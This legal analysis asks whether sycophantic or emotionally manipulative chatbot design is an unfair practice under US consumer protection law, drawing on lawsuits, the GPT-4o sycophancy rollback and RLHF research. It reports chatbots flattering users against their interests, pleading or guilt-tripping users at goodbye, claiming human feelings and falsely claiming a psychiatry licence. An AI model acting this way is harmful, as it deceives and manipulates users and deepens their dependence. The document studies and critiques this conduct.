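# Is Sycophantic or Emotionally Manipulative Chatbot Design an Unfair Practice?

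## The unfairness test and where it comes from

US consumer protection law forbids businesses to use unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban, has applied this test to tractors, termite contracts and consumer loans. The test can also apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, cultivates their dependence or discourages them from leaving, if a regulator proves the harm, but the question is still open. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether flattery by a chatbot is unfair.

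In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* accuses the maker of Character.AI, an app of customisable chatbot characters, of "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices". At least ten states have since sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eight of them filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust and then abused that trust. In May 2025, a judge allowed a private suit that a mother brought against Character.AI and Google after her son's suicide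 to go forward, as Claims Journal reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025), but a refusal to dismiss a case does not settle whether the design was unfair.

### The behaviours and the products

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For instance, a chatbot might tell a user that a weak business plan is excellent. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that a user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. Heavy use or fondness alone does not meet that definition. In a legal case, sycophancy could be the "practice", because it is how a company's product behaves, and dependence could be the "injury", because it happens to a person. A regulator has to prove both and the connection between them.

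The products also differ. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot sold for many tasks, although some people also use one for company. A companion chatbot is one its maker designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character with a continuing relationship to the user. People who open a companion app have chosen warmth and may value it. Flattery is harder to defend as part of what the customer wanted when someone has only asked a general assistant to check a contract.

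### What the statute requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. Congress worded the definition of "unfair", in 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), as a restraint on the agency. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice meets three conditions, so an unfairness claim fails if any one of them is not met.

**Substantial injury.** The practice must be one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The words "likely to cause" allow a case before the harm has happened, but unfairness cases usually involve completed harms, as the FTC (1984) observed in *International Harvester*, the first decision to explain the modern test at length. An injury can be substantial if it is grave for a few people or small for very many. In a 2003 paper, J. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's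 consumer protection bureau, illustrated the second kind with Orkin, a pest-control company that raised the annual fee on 207,000 fixed-price contracts by about seven dollars each and collected more than $7.5 million. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, and emotional distress alone ordinarily does not.

The injury must also be "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". The FTC explained this condition in its Unfairness Statement, a policy letter it sent to two senators in December 1980. The agency expects people to look after themselves by choosing among products, and it steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. One case it cited involved a dance studio whose sales teams refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. Another involved sellers of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients,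 whom the FTC regarded as unusually easy to influence.

**Countervailing benefits.** Finally, the injury must be "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". The FTC also counts the burdens a remedy would impose, including any loss of innovation. Read literally, the wording favours the regulator when harm and benefit are equal, since an equal benefit does not outweigh the harm. But Beales advised the agency to stay out of cases where harm and benefit are closely balanced or the injury is in dispute.

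Under the subsection's final rule, the FTC may consider established public policies along with other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness. A statute restricting companion chatbots could therefore support an argument that such products do harm, but it could not establish unfairness on its own. Under the 1980 letter, a policy on which the agency relies heavily should also be widely shared, rather than the isolated decision of one state or one court.

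### How the test took its present form

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it because it expected businesses to invent new ones. The original ban covered only "unfair methods of competition". In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so that the agency could protect consumers directly. Four years earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld an order against a seller of penny candy whose packs tempted children to buy inferior sweets in the hope of finding a prize. The Court objected that the method exploited children "who are unable to protect themselves". This objection concerned how the product worked on its buyers and did not depend on any false claim about the sweets.

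In a 1964 rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC named three factors for judging whether a practice was unfair: whether it offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted those factors in a footnote in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), a case about a company that issued trading stamps to shoppers and suppressed the businesses that let people swap or sell them. The FTC lost because its decision rested on harm to competition and it could not switch to a consumer theory on appeal. But the justices also held that the FTC could, "like a court of equity", consider public values beyond the antitrust laws, and they gave no sign of disapproving of the three factors. The agency went on to rely heavily on this limited support.

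If those factors had survived intact, a case against a flattering chatbot would be much easier to bring. A regulator could argue that simulating affection to keep a lonely person online is oppressive, and might not need to measure anything.

These factors did not survive, and the usual explanation is a fight over children's television. According to Beales, the FTC of the 1970s treated any one factor as enough to make a practice unfair, and proposed rules with little regard to whether consumers were worse off. Beales describes the most notorious proposal, from 1978, as a ban on all advertising directed to children, which the agency justified by calling such advertising immoral and unscrupulous. Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The two accounts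 agree on the reaction. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would "turn the agency into a great national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse for several days, barred it from using unfairness in new rules to restrict advertising, and did not reauthorise the agency for fourteen years.

The FTC responded to this pressure with the Unfairness Statement, which all five commissioners signed. The Unfairness Statement made consumer injury the main criterion, set out the three conditions an injury must meet, and dropped the "unethical" factor as an independent ground. The commissioners considered that factor largely redundant because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy as well. They still allowed that a very clear public policy might support a case without separate proof of injury. The agency retreated from that position in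 a 1982 letter to Congress, and Congress ruled it out in August 1994 by writing the three conditions and the secondary role of public policy into § 45(n).

Luke Herrine, a legal scholar, disputes much of this history. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (Herrine, 2021) argues that the 1970s initiatives were popular and that the backlash came from businesses whose profits they threatened. In Herrine's view, the law was narrowed by the economists and lawyers who took over the agency after the 1980 letter, not by the letter itself, and their outlook has been the main limit on the unfairness power ever since. Neither account is disinterested, and Beales ran the bureau whose approach is at issue. The disagreement mostly affects how bold an agency could be within the test. The words of § 45(n) bind the FTC whichever version of the 1970s is right.

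Enforcement of the unfairness test has changed in emphasis, though its text has not. *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (Herrine, 2023) described regulators turning away from "preserving choice" and towards a more direct judgment of consumers' interests. Two years later, the FTC's consumer protection director returned to consumer choice. Speaking about privacy and in a personal capacity, Mufarrige (2025) argued in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* for using Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test. A case against chatbot design would probably have to fit this approach to interest the present leadership. An argument that emotional pressure distorts a user's decision to stop talking fits it better than one that people ought to have healthier friendships.

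### Unfairness and deception

Deception is easier to prove than unfairness when the facts allow it. The FTC (1983) set out its approach to deception in a separate policy statement and summarised the elements a year later in *International Harvester*. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and the misleading effect must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency does not have to show that anyone was injured, and it does not weigh benefits because it presumes that deception has no significant ones. It treats deception as a subset of unfairness with a streamlined test.

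A suit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026 contains a clear example of a deceptive statement. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that a Character.AI character called Emilie, when asked, confirmed that it was licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Pennsylvania sued under its medical practice law, not consumer law, but the alleged statement is a false claim of fact that would matter to anybody looking for treatment.

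In a hypothetical case, a user writes every night to a companion chatbot about a quarrel with a sister. The chatbot praises the user's judgment, agrees that the sister is to blame and, whenever the user signs off, pleads with them to stay a few more minutes. After some months, the user has stopped seeing the family. A regulator might find no false statement of fact in those conversations, since praise and sympathy are opinions. The practice could still be unfair if the company's design choices produced this pattern and the harm met the three conditions.

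*International Harvester* shows how a practice can be unfair without being deceptive. The company had made about 1.3 million petrol tractors on which a hot fuel tank could spray burning fuel over the driver if someone loosened the cap. Twelve such accidents are known to have caused injury, one of them fatal. An administrative judge found that the company knew or should have known of the danger by 1963, but it did not send out a full warning until 1980. The FTC held that this silence was unfair but not deceptive. A seller implies that a product is reasonably fit for use, and an accident rate below 0.001 per cent over four decades did not make that untrue. The silence was still unfair because the burns were severe, the warning campaign cost little by comparison, at about $2.8 million, and farmers could not reasonably have avoided the danger. They had heard that loosening a hot cap was bad practice,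 but nobody had told them what could happen if they did it.

A chatbot company that says nothing about its model's tendency to flatter is in a similar position. Its silence is hard to call a lie, but it may still leave users exposed to a risk they do not understand. The comparison is weaker on causation, because a family estrangement is harder to attribute to a chatbot than burns are to a fuel tank.

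A deception claim remains possible where a company has made promises. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which developers who steer a model towards undisclosed objectives are probably deceiving users, who expect the most accurate answer available. Its examples mostly concern political slant, but the same reasoning could apply to a model tuned for engagement. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, which ordinary customers do not take literally, and that a request for advice about a marriage has no single accurate answer. If Sayyed is right, deception law will have most trouble with the personal conversations in which flattery seems likely to do the most damage. An unfairness claim avoids that difficulty but requires fuller proof, with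 evidence of actual or likely injury and an accounting of what users gain.

Intent is not an element of either charge. Under § 45(n), the FTC does not have to show that a company meant to hurt its users or even meant its model to flatter them, so it can challenge sycophancy that emerged as an unwanted by-product of training on the same terms as sycophancy that a product team requested. Because the "unethical" factor is no longer part of the test, proof of a cynical motive would not by itself satisfy any of the three conditions. A company's knowledge does matter for civil penalties. To collect them for breach of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC must show that the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

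## Which chatbot behaviours can be charged as a practice

Section 5 covers "acts or practices", so a complaint has to identify something the company did. "Addictive AI" describes an injury, not conduct, and a charge that broad covers the whole product. All the comfort the chatbot has given lonely people then counts in the company's favour. If the complaint instead challenges the practice of sending guilt-laden pleas to users who have just said goodbye, the company has to explain what good those pleas do.

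The FTC's *NGL Complaint*, against the makers of an anonymous messaging app, shows how specific a charge can be. It alleges that the defendants often wrote messages themselves, passed them off as coming from users' contacts, and lured young users into buying subscriptions to find out who had sent them. The complaint also ties the conduct to people who could change it, including a co-founder who "personally coded and designed" much of the app. Control also matters because an order is useful only if the company can stop what the order forbids.

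### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, an app that offers AI friends and romantic partners. Encode, one of the three, said the complaint accused the app's owner, Luka, of both deceptive and unfair practices. Part of the complaint concerned advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical validation, misstated scientific research and ran testimonials from people who did not exist. These are ordinary deception claims, which do not depend on the chatbot behaving badly.

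The groups' other allegations concerned design, including that Replika's human-like features induce emotional dependence. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, reported two examples. Bots allegedly sent blurred "romantic" images that, when clicked, led to an invitation to buy the premium version. They also allegedly sent messages about upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, accused the bots of "love-bombing" users with intimate messages early on. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

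The upgrade prompts are a stronger basis for an unfairness charge than the chatbot's human-likeness. The company's logs should record when the prompts appear, somebody presumably wrote the rule that triggers them, and Luka could remove them and leave the companion intact. Every companion chatbot seems human, and that is much of what its customers want. A charge against human-likeness would also have met resistance at the agency, whose new head, Andrew Ferguson, had written in a 2024 dissent on targeted advertising that regulators should "avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

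### Six candidate behaviours

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what users of such products encounter. Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, and thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chat histories. They coined the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. The term is too general to use as a legal charge, but the interviews contain examples of at least six narrower behaviours.

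Flattery and validation are the most widespread of the behaviours considered here and the hardest to separate from good service. One woman told her companion chatbot that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust it more and seek its judgment more often.

Guilt and neediness are easier to isolate. When a man who used ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying, the chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant said that her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. In the most serious example, a Character.AI character responded to a break-up by threatening to kill itself.

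Some chatbots claim human feeling or existence. One told its user that its existence "was simply the truth". Another assured a woman that it would find her if it came into the real world, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". A regulator could charge some of these statements as deception, but that charge would not cover every case. One man knew his companion was virtual, and said she knew it too, but he was still "deeply, deeply moved" when the chatbot said it wished it could cook for him.

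Unprompted follow-up questions are a weaker candidate. Participants said their companions ended each turn with a question, even at natural stopping points. But follow-up questions are often useful, so a complaint would have to define which ones are unnecessary. Companies can evidently make that distinction. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when users ask for casual advice.

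The same release draws more heavily on past chats, uploaded files and connected email, which spares users from repeating themselves. Memory itself is therefore a poor basis for a charge, but its use to deepen attachment is a more promising one. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend when her companion chatbot sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and adding, "I could be better." The company had built a system that let the chatbot contact her when she had not opened the app.

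Paywalls at emotional moments are the most conventional candidate for an unfair-practice charge, because billing rules are ordinary software. A woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments said that winning him back quickly used up her free messages, "and then you have to pay for more". Her account shows that quarrels led to payments, but it cannot show that anyone designed the quarrels for that purpose.

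The study's sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, chose which excerpts to share, so the study shows that these behaviours occur but not how often. Users' accounts also cannot establish what designers intended, although Chen and Hiniker write of systems "designed to hold onto" people. A user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure in a book who had a mental illness.

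### How training on approval produces flattery

Researchers have studied the technical origin of flattery more closely than that of any other candidate behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company typically starts by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. It then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

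Training a chatbot on human preferences can make it sycophantic if people prefer answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former government technologists, describes a 2023 study of 266 common misconceptions by the AI company Anthropic. Models trained on human preferences often favoured a convincing reply that affirmed the misconception over a more accurate one.

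Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the final training step acts on such a bias. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the company pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For a given prompt, agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when agreement is positively correlated with that multiplier among the original model's answers. If the push is weak, agreement increases exactly when answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it.

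Suppose that a model endorses a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, and that every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting answer. The formula raises the rate to about 54 per cent with β at 1, and to 76 per cent with β at 2, even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. The shift is smaller where the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little variation to amplify.

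In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such score gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a choice between two answers cannot separate "genuinely better" from "merely more agreeable", and that collecting more such choices will therefore not help. How much the preference data are to blame is still disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) indicates. A regulator can show that the developer has control without settling that question, because the developer runs every stage of the training.

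### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

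Several layers of testing then failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated tests "generally looked good". In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests OpenAI required before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later conceded that "this was the wrong call".

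For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and a regulator would want the internal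 messages.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples. ChatGPT said that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, and it told someone who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

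In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Three days after the rollback ended, OpenAI published a fuller account, acknowledging that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

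A complaint confined to those few days would probably miss much of the conduct. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. In August 2025 the company introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people still used it every day, and some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

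### Measuring flattery and telling it apart from warmth

In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. Several public benchmarks now exist, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses three that measure different things. In SycEval, a model answers factual questions and then has its answers disputed. The key figure is "regressive" sycophancy, or how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. An older test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model mirrors users' stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, in which a model is too protective of how users want to see themselves.

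The ELEPHANT benchmark comes closest to the personal conversations that worry regulators. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it scores models on validating users' emotions and perspectives, replying indirectly instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem without question. SYCON Bench measures how soon a model first changes its position in a multi-turn debate and how often it changes again. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues on interpersonal advice, in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

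None of these scores measures injury, and some could penalise kindness. Validating someone's emotions after a bereavement, for example, is not flattery. *FIGS* (2026) addresses this with a test of multi-turn sycophancy that does not penalise empathy. Empathy and sycophancy are also hard to separate in training. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper whose title states that training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

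A workable boundary separates a chatbot's tone from the substance of its answers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (roughly, getting along with users) and epistemic integrity (roughly, being honest with them). OpenAI drew a similar line in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. Under those rules, as quoted by Georgetown Law, the assistant may empathise with a user's reasons for a belief but "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user".

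An investigator could test for this directly by submitting the facts of the sisters' quarrel from the earlier example twice, once from each sister's point of view. Comforting both sisters would only show warmth, but telling each that the other is to blame would be sycophantic, whatever the tone. This test works less well for companion chatbots, whose users may have asked for a partner who always takes their side.

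### When users say goodbye

Pleas made as a user is leaving are easier to define, and the strongest study of any of the six candidates is about them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the most engaged ones.

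They then audited six popular companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders classified the companions' replies and found manipulation after 59.0 per cent of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57.0 per cent on Talkie, 31.0 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to about 31 per cent. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the farewells and only the apps' replies were real.

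De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of these tactics on adults who had talked to a purpose-built companion chatbot for fifteen minutes. The 1,161 people in the final sample each said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Wording in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
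|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3.2% | Not tested |
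| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 0.23 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint of something left unsaid worked best, and the paper's claim that manipulation boosts engagement "by up to 14×" comes from that result. The effect was modest in absolute terms, since people stayed 98 seconds on average instead of 16. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic does not depend on a long relationship.

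The reasons people stayed matter more to an unfairness case than the extra minute does, because a company could have called the message a service if people had stayed for fun. Enjoyment did not explain the effect in either experiment. Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained many of the extra messages that the other tactics drew. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75.4 per cent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8 per cent the person replied politely, as they might to a human being.

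In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. The average intention to quit the app was 45.6 after a neutral ending, 70.0 after "I need you" and 73.8 after the coercive message. Those two messages also made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The unfinished remark had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral ending. This tactic held people longest but provoked the least resentment, so a regulator who waits for complaints may never hear about it.

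The study is limited as evidence because its participants were adults in single sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot, and they reported whether they intended to quit an imaginary app. De Freitas and colleagues left the question of lasting psychological harm to future research. Flourish's clean record cannot prove that commercial motives caused the other five apps' behaviour, since Flourish differs from them in many ways, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without pleading with them to stay.

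### Whether an unplanned behaviour is a practice

A company might respond that nobody wrote the offending words. A language model generates a new reply each time, partly in response to what the user has said, and may behave in ways its developers did not expect. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, made a similar point in 2024, saying that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat. Some research supports her. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the farewell tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of training. Georgetown Law says that no single feature turns sycophancy on or off.

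A chatbot's behaviour can be treated as the company's practice even if it was unplanned, because the company chose the objective, tested the result and shipped it. Section 5 does not require intent. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI picked the reward signals, saw that users liked the outcome, heard its testers' doubts and released the model to everyone. It changed the behaviour within days of deciding to. OpenAI says the signals it picks and the weight it gives each one determine how the finished model behaves. Such control is routine, and in January 2026 the company rewrote a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

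One weakness in the reply is that A/B tests may shape models less than critics assume, because a company uses each one only to decide whether to accept or reject a proposed update. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes this argument and suggests that such testing has probably not played a major role so far, though it predicts that this will change. A second weakness is that a company's knowledge of the problem matters in practice, even though the statute does not require it. A charge that a company learned its approval-trained model flattered people, and kept it in service without testing for the problem or warning anyone, is more persuasive than a charge based on the first release that went wrong.

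Frequency also helps distinguish a practice from an accident. A reply that follows 59 per cent of farewells on one app is a regular feature of the product, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. The suicide threat that Chen and Hiniker recorded is far more alarming, but it is a single report about a character that a user created. A regulator wanting to act on it would do better to charge something the platform controls, such as a failure to block threats of self-harm when someone tries to leave.

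## Which harms count as substantial injury

Once a regulator has named the practice, it has to prove that the practice injured people. Much of the harm from chatbots is emotional, such as guilt, grief or growing dependence. But the FTC wrote in its 1980 Unfairness Statement that harm of this subjective kind does "not ordinarily" make a practice unfair.

### The rule on emotional harm and its exception

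As its only example of the rule, the FTC said it would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs, a possibility the Association of National Advertisers had raised. Elsewhere in the letter, the agency said it relied largely on "objective economic analysis" to establish injury, which is difficult to apply to feelings. The advertising example is a poor match for a chatbot user who has become ill after months of conversation, because an offended viewer has lost nothing. But the FTC did not limit the rule to offended viewers, and a defendant would quote it in full.

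A footnote makes an exception for extreme cases, in which emotional effects "might possibly be considered" as grounds for calling a practice unfair if there were clear proof of a tangible injury. The FTC compared this to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. Although Congress, not the FTC, decided to ban those calls, the comparison is useful to a regulator because the calls, like a companion chatbot's repeated pleas, work by wearing a person down.

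The Senate committee that worked on § 45(n) used similar language in 1993, writing that emotional and subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair". A federal appeals court noted this in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Eleventh Circuit, 2016). Because of the word "alone", emotional harm could still count when it comes with a medical bill or a lost job.

The rule also limits which injuries count, but it doesn't limit which methods a company can be charged with using. The dance studio in the 1980 letter used what the FTC called "emotional high-pressure sales tactics", and its customers ended up bound by contracts. A regulator can therefore charge emotional manipulation as the practice and prove an injury other than emotional harm.

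Another way to avoid the rule is to plead deception, which requires no proof of injury. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight states' suits accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* also puts deception first.

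### Non-monetary harm in FTC cases

The FTC has often alleged emotional harm, but usually alongside harm a court can quantify. *In the Matter of Support King, LLC*, the FTC's complaint against the seller of SpyFone, concerned an app that let buyers secretly track another person's location, read their messages and switch on their phone's microphone. The agency alleged that stalkers used such monitoring to inflict emotional abuse and physical harm, "including death". Victims paid for therapy and for moving away from their abusers, and their depression, anxiety and fear outlasted the stalking. The FTC (2021) announced that it was banning the company and its chief executive from the surveillance business, the first such ban it had obtained over stalking software. The case ended in a settlement, and the FTC has since refused a petition to lift or change the order.

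In 2018 the FTC and Nevada sued the operators of MyEx.com, which solicited intimate pictures of people without their consent and charged those people between $499 and $2,800 for removal. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission and State of Nevada v. EMP Media, Inc* (2018) lists "depression, anxiety, loss of reputation, and safety fears" among the injuries, along with the cost of medication and counselling, legal fees, lost jobs and time spent with the police. The FTC reported that a court ordered the operators to pay more than $2 million, but this was a default judgment, so nobody had argued the other side.

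Mondaq's *Section 5 Unfairness* (2015), by a lawyer who joined the FTC in 1977, sharply criticizes the agency's earlier settlement with Craig Brittain, who ran a similar site. It argues that emotional distress is not normally enough to count as substantial injury and that the people in the pictures were not Brittain's consumers. It adds that the agency chose a defendant who had made only $12,000 from the site and was unlikely to fight. The argument about consumers would not help a chatbot company, because its injured users are usually its own customers.

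These cases only partly apply to a conversation the user sought. They do support proving anxiety through tangible consequences, such as a therapy bill or a lost job. A chatbot company is also more directly linked to the harm, because its own product generates the words, whereas stalkers and former partners did much of the damage in the earlier cases. But SpyFone's victims did not know about the app, and MyEx's victims had not agreed to appear on the site. Both groups suffered an invasion of privacy, and 38 states had already outlawed some sharing of intimate images. Praising a customer who has asked for an opinion is not a recognised wrong of that kind.

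LabMD, a medical laboratory, contested the FTC's case against it. A file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused the file. The FTC held that the disclosure was itself a substantial injury, a "privacy harm" that might have affected patients' reputations or emotions. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit suspended the agency's order during the appeal, partly because it was "not clear" that a reasonable reading of § 45(n) covered such intangible harm. The judges applied a standard that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of the law.

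That ruling was preliminary. The FTC (2017) replied in its brief that neither the text nor the history of § 45(n) rules out intangible injury. In the court's final decision in 2018, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that the agency was right about the injury, but rejected the order because of its wording. According to *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the 2016 ruling still allows claims for intangible harm, but not for emotional impact alone.

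Tjoflat added that a standard of unfairness must come from a well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. In LabMD's case, the source was negligence law. This requirement could matter for chatbots because negligence law readily covers carelessness that leads to physical injury, but much less clearly covers a lost friendship.

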